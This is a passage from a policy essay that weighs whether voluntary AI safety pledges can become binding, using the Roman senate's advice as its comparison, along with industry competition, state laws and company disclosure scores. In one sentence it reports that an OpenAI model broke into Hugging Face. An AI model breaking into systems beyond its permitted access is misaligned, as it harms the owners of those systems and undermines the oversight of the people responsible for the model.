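The senate's advice had centuries of custom behind it, which AI guidance can't acquire in a few years. By the traditional date of its founding, the Republic was 336 years old when Popillius sold his captives, while the first White House pledge is less than three and a half years old. But age alone did not produce the senate's influence. Mommsen, in his *History of Rome*, called the senate's rise a complete revolution behind unchanged forms, in which a body that existed merely to give advice took over the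 government. If he was right, the senate gained its position by taking power from the magistrates, whereas AI companies have grown richer and more powerful since they began making pledges.

### Rivals, foreigners and elections

Romans competed fiercely too, as the two consuls of 171 BC did for the command in Macedonia. But the senate usually decided who got such a command, so defying it hurt a man's chances. AI companies compete for customers, who may reward whoever releases first. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the company's revised safety policy by saying that it could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". On the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its model broke into Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary, company emails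 showed executives calling for faster testing.

Wildeford describes this competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers each earn 10 if both keep an expensive safeguard and 6 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that developer earns 12 and the other earns 4. Each therefore earns 2 more by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both drop it than if both keep it. If both expected to pay a penalty larger than 2 for dropping the safeguard, each would do better to keep it.

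Advice can therefore work if those who refuse it reliably lose more than they gain. The penalty doesn't have to come from a law, but in the AI cases few non-legal penalties have looked large enough.

Foreign competitors make such a penalty harder to arrange. Carthage and Macedon fought Rome, but their generals did not compete with Romans for the consulship. A developer that accepts a costly limit in Washington or Brussels may worry about competition from a company in another country that doesn't. Even Dario Amodei, the signatory whom Duball presents as the loudest voice for slowing development, said after the accord that everyone needed to work together "to make sure we can win" safely.

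Elections also interrupt the advice. The senate changed a little each year as members died and new quaestors joined, whereas a new president can replace the leadership of every relevant agency. A practice can still survive a change of president, as when Trump made Obama's cybersecurity framework compulsory for federal agencies.

AI guidance mostly lacks the features that made the Roman senate's advice binding in practice. Repeated dealings and government contracts are the best partial matches, and both depend on officials with legal power or money. That power or money could still make AI guidance binding in practice, but the Roman custom of deference is no reason to expect it.

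### The optimists' case

Wildeford describes a modern way for voluntary guidance to become binding without a body like the Roman senate. Companies write their own safety policies, governments gather them into shared pledges, and firms learn what works. Practices that work become industry best practice, and legislators can make them compulsory if too few companies follow them. He cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations before those standards became the basis of federal rules. Trying a practice voluntarily also gives legislators evidence that a rule will work, which helps because it is hard to write good rules for a new technology in advance.

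BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* likewise argues that voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators and courts, though the organisation runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in the claim. Wildeford adds that pledges do not have to cover everything, because existing law already covers some misuse. For example, a consultant received a $6 million fine under a 1991 law for illegal robocalls imitating President Biden's voice.

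California's SB 53 is the best support for this route. It was signed two years after Anthropic published the first safety framework, and it made a practice of the leading developers compulsory, though it set no common limit on dangerous models. The 2026 accord fits this sequence poorly. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord's main demands, internal controls and outside auditors, also appear in state rules and draft federal ones. Illinois had already made audits compulsory, so in that case the pledge followed the law.

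Aviation may also be a poor guide. An airline that cut corners risked killing its own passengers and losing the rest of its customers, while many of the worst uses of AI would harm people who never bought the product. Wildeford himself doubts that the usual route is fast enough. He writes that industries often learn from accidents, such as a 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. AI might not allow a second attempt if the first failure were catastrophic. He also says the route works only if governments and the public keep watching.

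### The sceptics' case

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher quotes, predicted that safety frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that training a leading model costs enormous sums, which investors and computing providers will not risk on a company that might shelve the product. A developer that first put safety ahead of profit would therefore have to prioritize profit or fall behind. They also thought public pressure would not hold companies to their frameworks, because Meta had published none at the time and seemed to suffer no harm.

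Gallagher treats Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause as confirmation of the prediction. It is strong evidence, since the company gave up its most demanding commitment before ever having to act on it. But "easily" is too strong, because Anthropic kept its existing protections and was publicly criticized for the change. In February 2025, Meta published the framework it had promised at Seoul. Routines and specialist teams are also hard to dismantle, and a company may have to answer to the FTC or its shareholders if it used a safety promise to win trust.

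Safety and profit also overlap more than the argument implies. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model fell short of the company's standard. A serious accident can bring lawsuits and frighten customers, and Duball reports that Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. But the overlap shrinks when a rival is close behind and the danger falls mainly on outsiders.

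Hermle and Leicht also worried that frameworks would make politicians think the problem was under control, and that any law based on them would inherit the companies' preferences. The three state laws partly support this, because companies still set their own limits. Duball calls the White House accord a stopgap for federal legislation. But California legislators tried the more independent kind of law that Hermle and Leicht preferred, SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. Without the companies' frameworks to copy, legislators might have passed nothing.

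### Disclosure and costly limits

Wildeford and the sceptics may each be right about a different kind of promise. A duty to publish information puts little burden on a company and is easy to check, while a limit on what the company may build or release can lose it a market. If that difference matters, promises to disclose information should become binding in practice before promises to limit development or release.

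Wang and colleagues' scores for the 2023 pledge allow a comparison within a single promise, to share information about risks.

| What the company had to show | Companies that did, of 16 |
|---|---|
| It had joined a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| It shared information with other companies | 9 |
| Its forum shared information about risks | 7 |
| It gave the government non-public information | 2 |

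Companies were most likely to do what committed them to the least. All sixteen earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by a government agency. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, partly because they had given those teams a role before launch.

These scores rest on what companies published, so they favour promises to publish. Half of the sixteen companies scored zero on the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, even though a reward scheme only works if outsiders know about it. This suggests that secrecy does not explain all the low marks for promises that required action.

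The other modern cases mostly fit the same pattern. In one revision, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and promised more frequent risk reports. The state laws require frameworks and incident reports, but no common limit. There are important exceptions. By statute, Illinois requires audits, which are more intrusive than publication, and the EU can force a model off the market. Obama's privacy bill is another exception, because it failed even though some of its rights, such as seeing one's own data, mainly required disclosure.

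Roman magistrates followed very expensive advice about fleets and legions, but the senate released public money to pay for them. An AI developer pays for its own safeguards and bears the cost of any delay. The closer comparison is Popillius, who refused when the senate asked him to refund his buyers.

Disclosure can still lead to stronger rules if people use what it reveals. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal precisely and specify the evidence needed to show that a company has met it. Customers, courts or legislators could use such evidence to penalize companies that fall short. Without it, a company can comply by publishing documents from which outsiders learn very little.

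### What one precedent can support

Historical comparisons do not have to match closely to be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. She found that researchers took concepts and warnings about failed approaches from the comparison, and that it widened the range of policies they considered. When a comparison serves as a warning, the differences between the two fields can be what makes it useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly draws on how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented data, while denying that AI companies must have the same motives.

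Hatz also lists three limits of historical evidence. History cannot be rerun with one condition changed, there may be only one case, and the surviving record may be biased. All three apply to Rome. Nobody can observe a Republic whose senate did not control the treasury, and Livy may have left out advice that magistrates quietly ignored.

Rome is also weak evidence of how often advice becomes binding, because it comes to mind as a precedent due to its senate's unusual success. Suppose, for illustration, that history offers 100 independent advisory bodies with no power to command, and that each had a 5 per cent chance of its advice becoming binding. The chance of at least one success would be about 99.4 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, a success would be practically certain. Someone looking for a success would almost certainly find one at either rate, so finding Rome does almost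 nothing to show which rate is right.

The modern cases aren't a random sample either. They are prominent, mostly American, and recent enough that several have no final outcome. Disputes over requests get more news coverage than quiet compliance, which may make voluntary guidance look weaker than it is. Famous successes such as the cybersecurity framework may make it look stronger. The share of the eight cases that ended in binding rules is therefore not a usable probability for AI.

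The cases can still test explanations. Rome shows that advice without legal force can govern powerful people, though the cases of Popillius and Caesar show that custom and standing are not always enough. Whether people follow advice may depend on whether the adviser controls something they want. This fits both the Roman decline and the American agencies that threatened budgets and delayed approvals, but those cases helped to suggest the idea, so they are weak evidence for it. A fairer test would start with a list of advisory bodies drawn up before anyone looked at how they fared, including those whose advice people ignored and later forgot.
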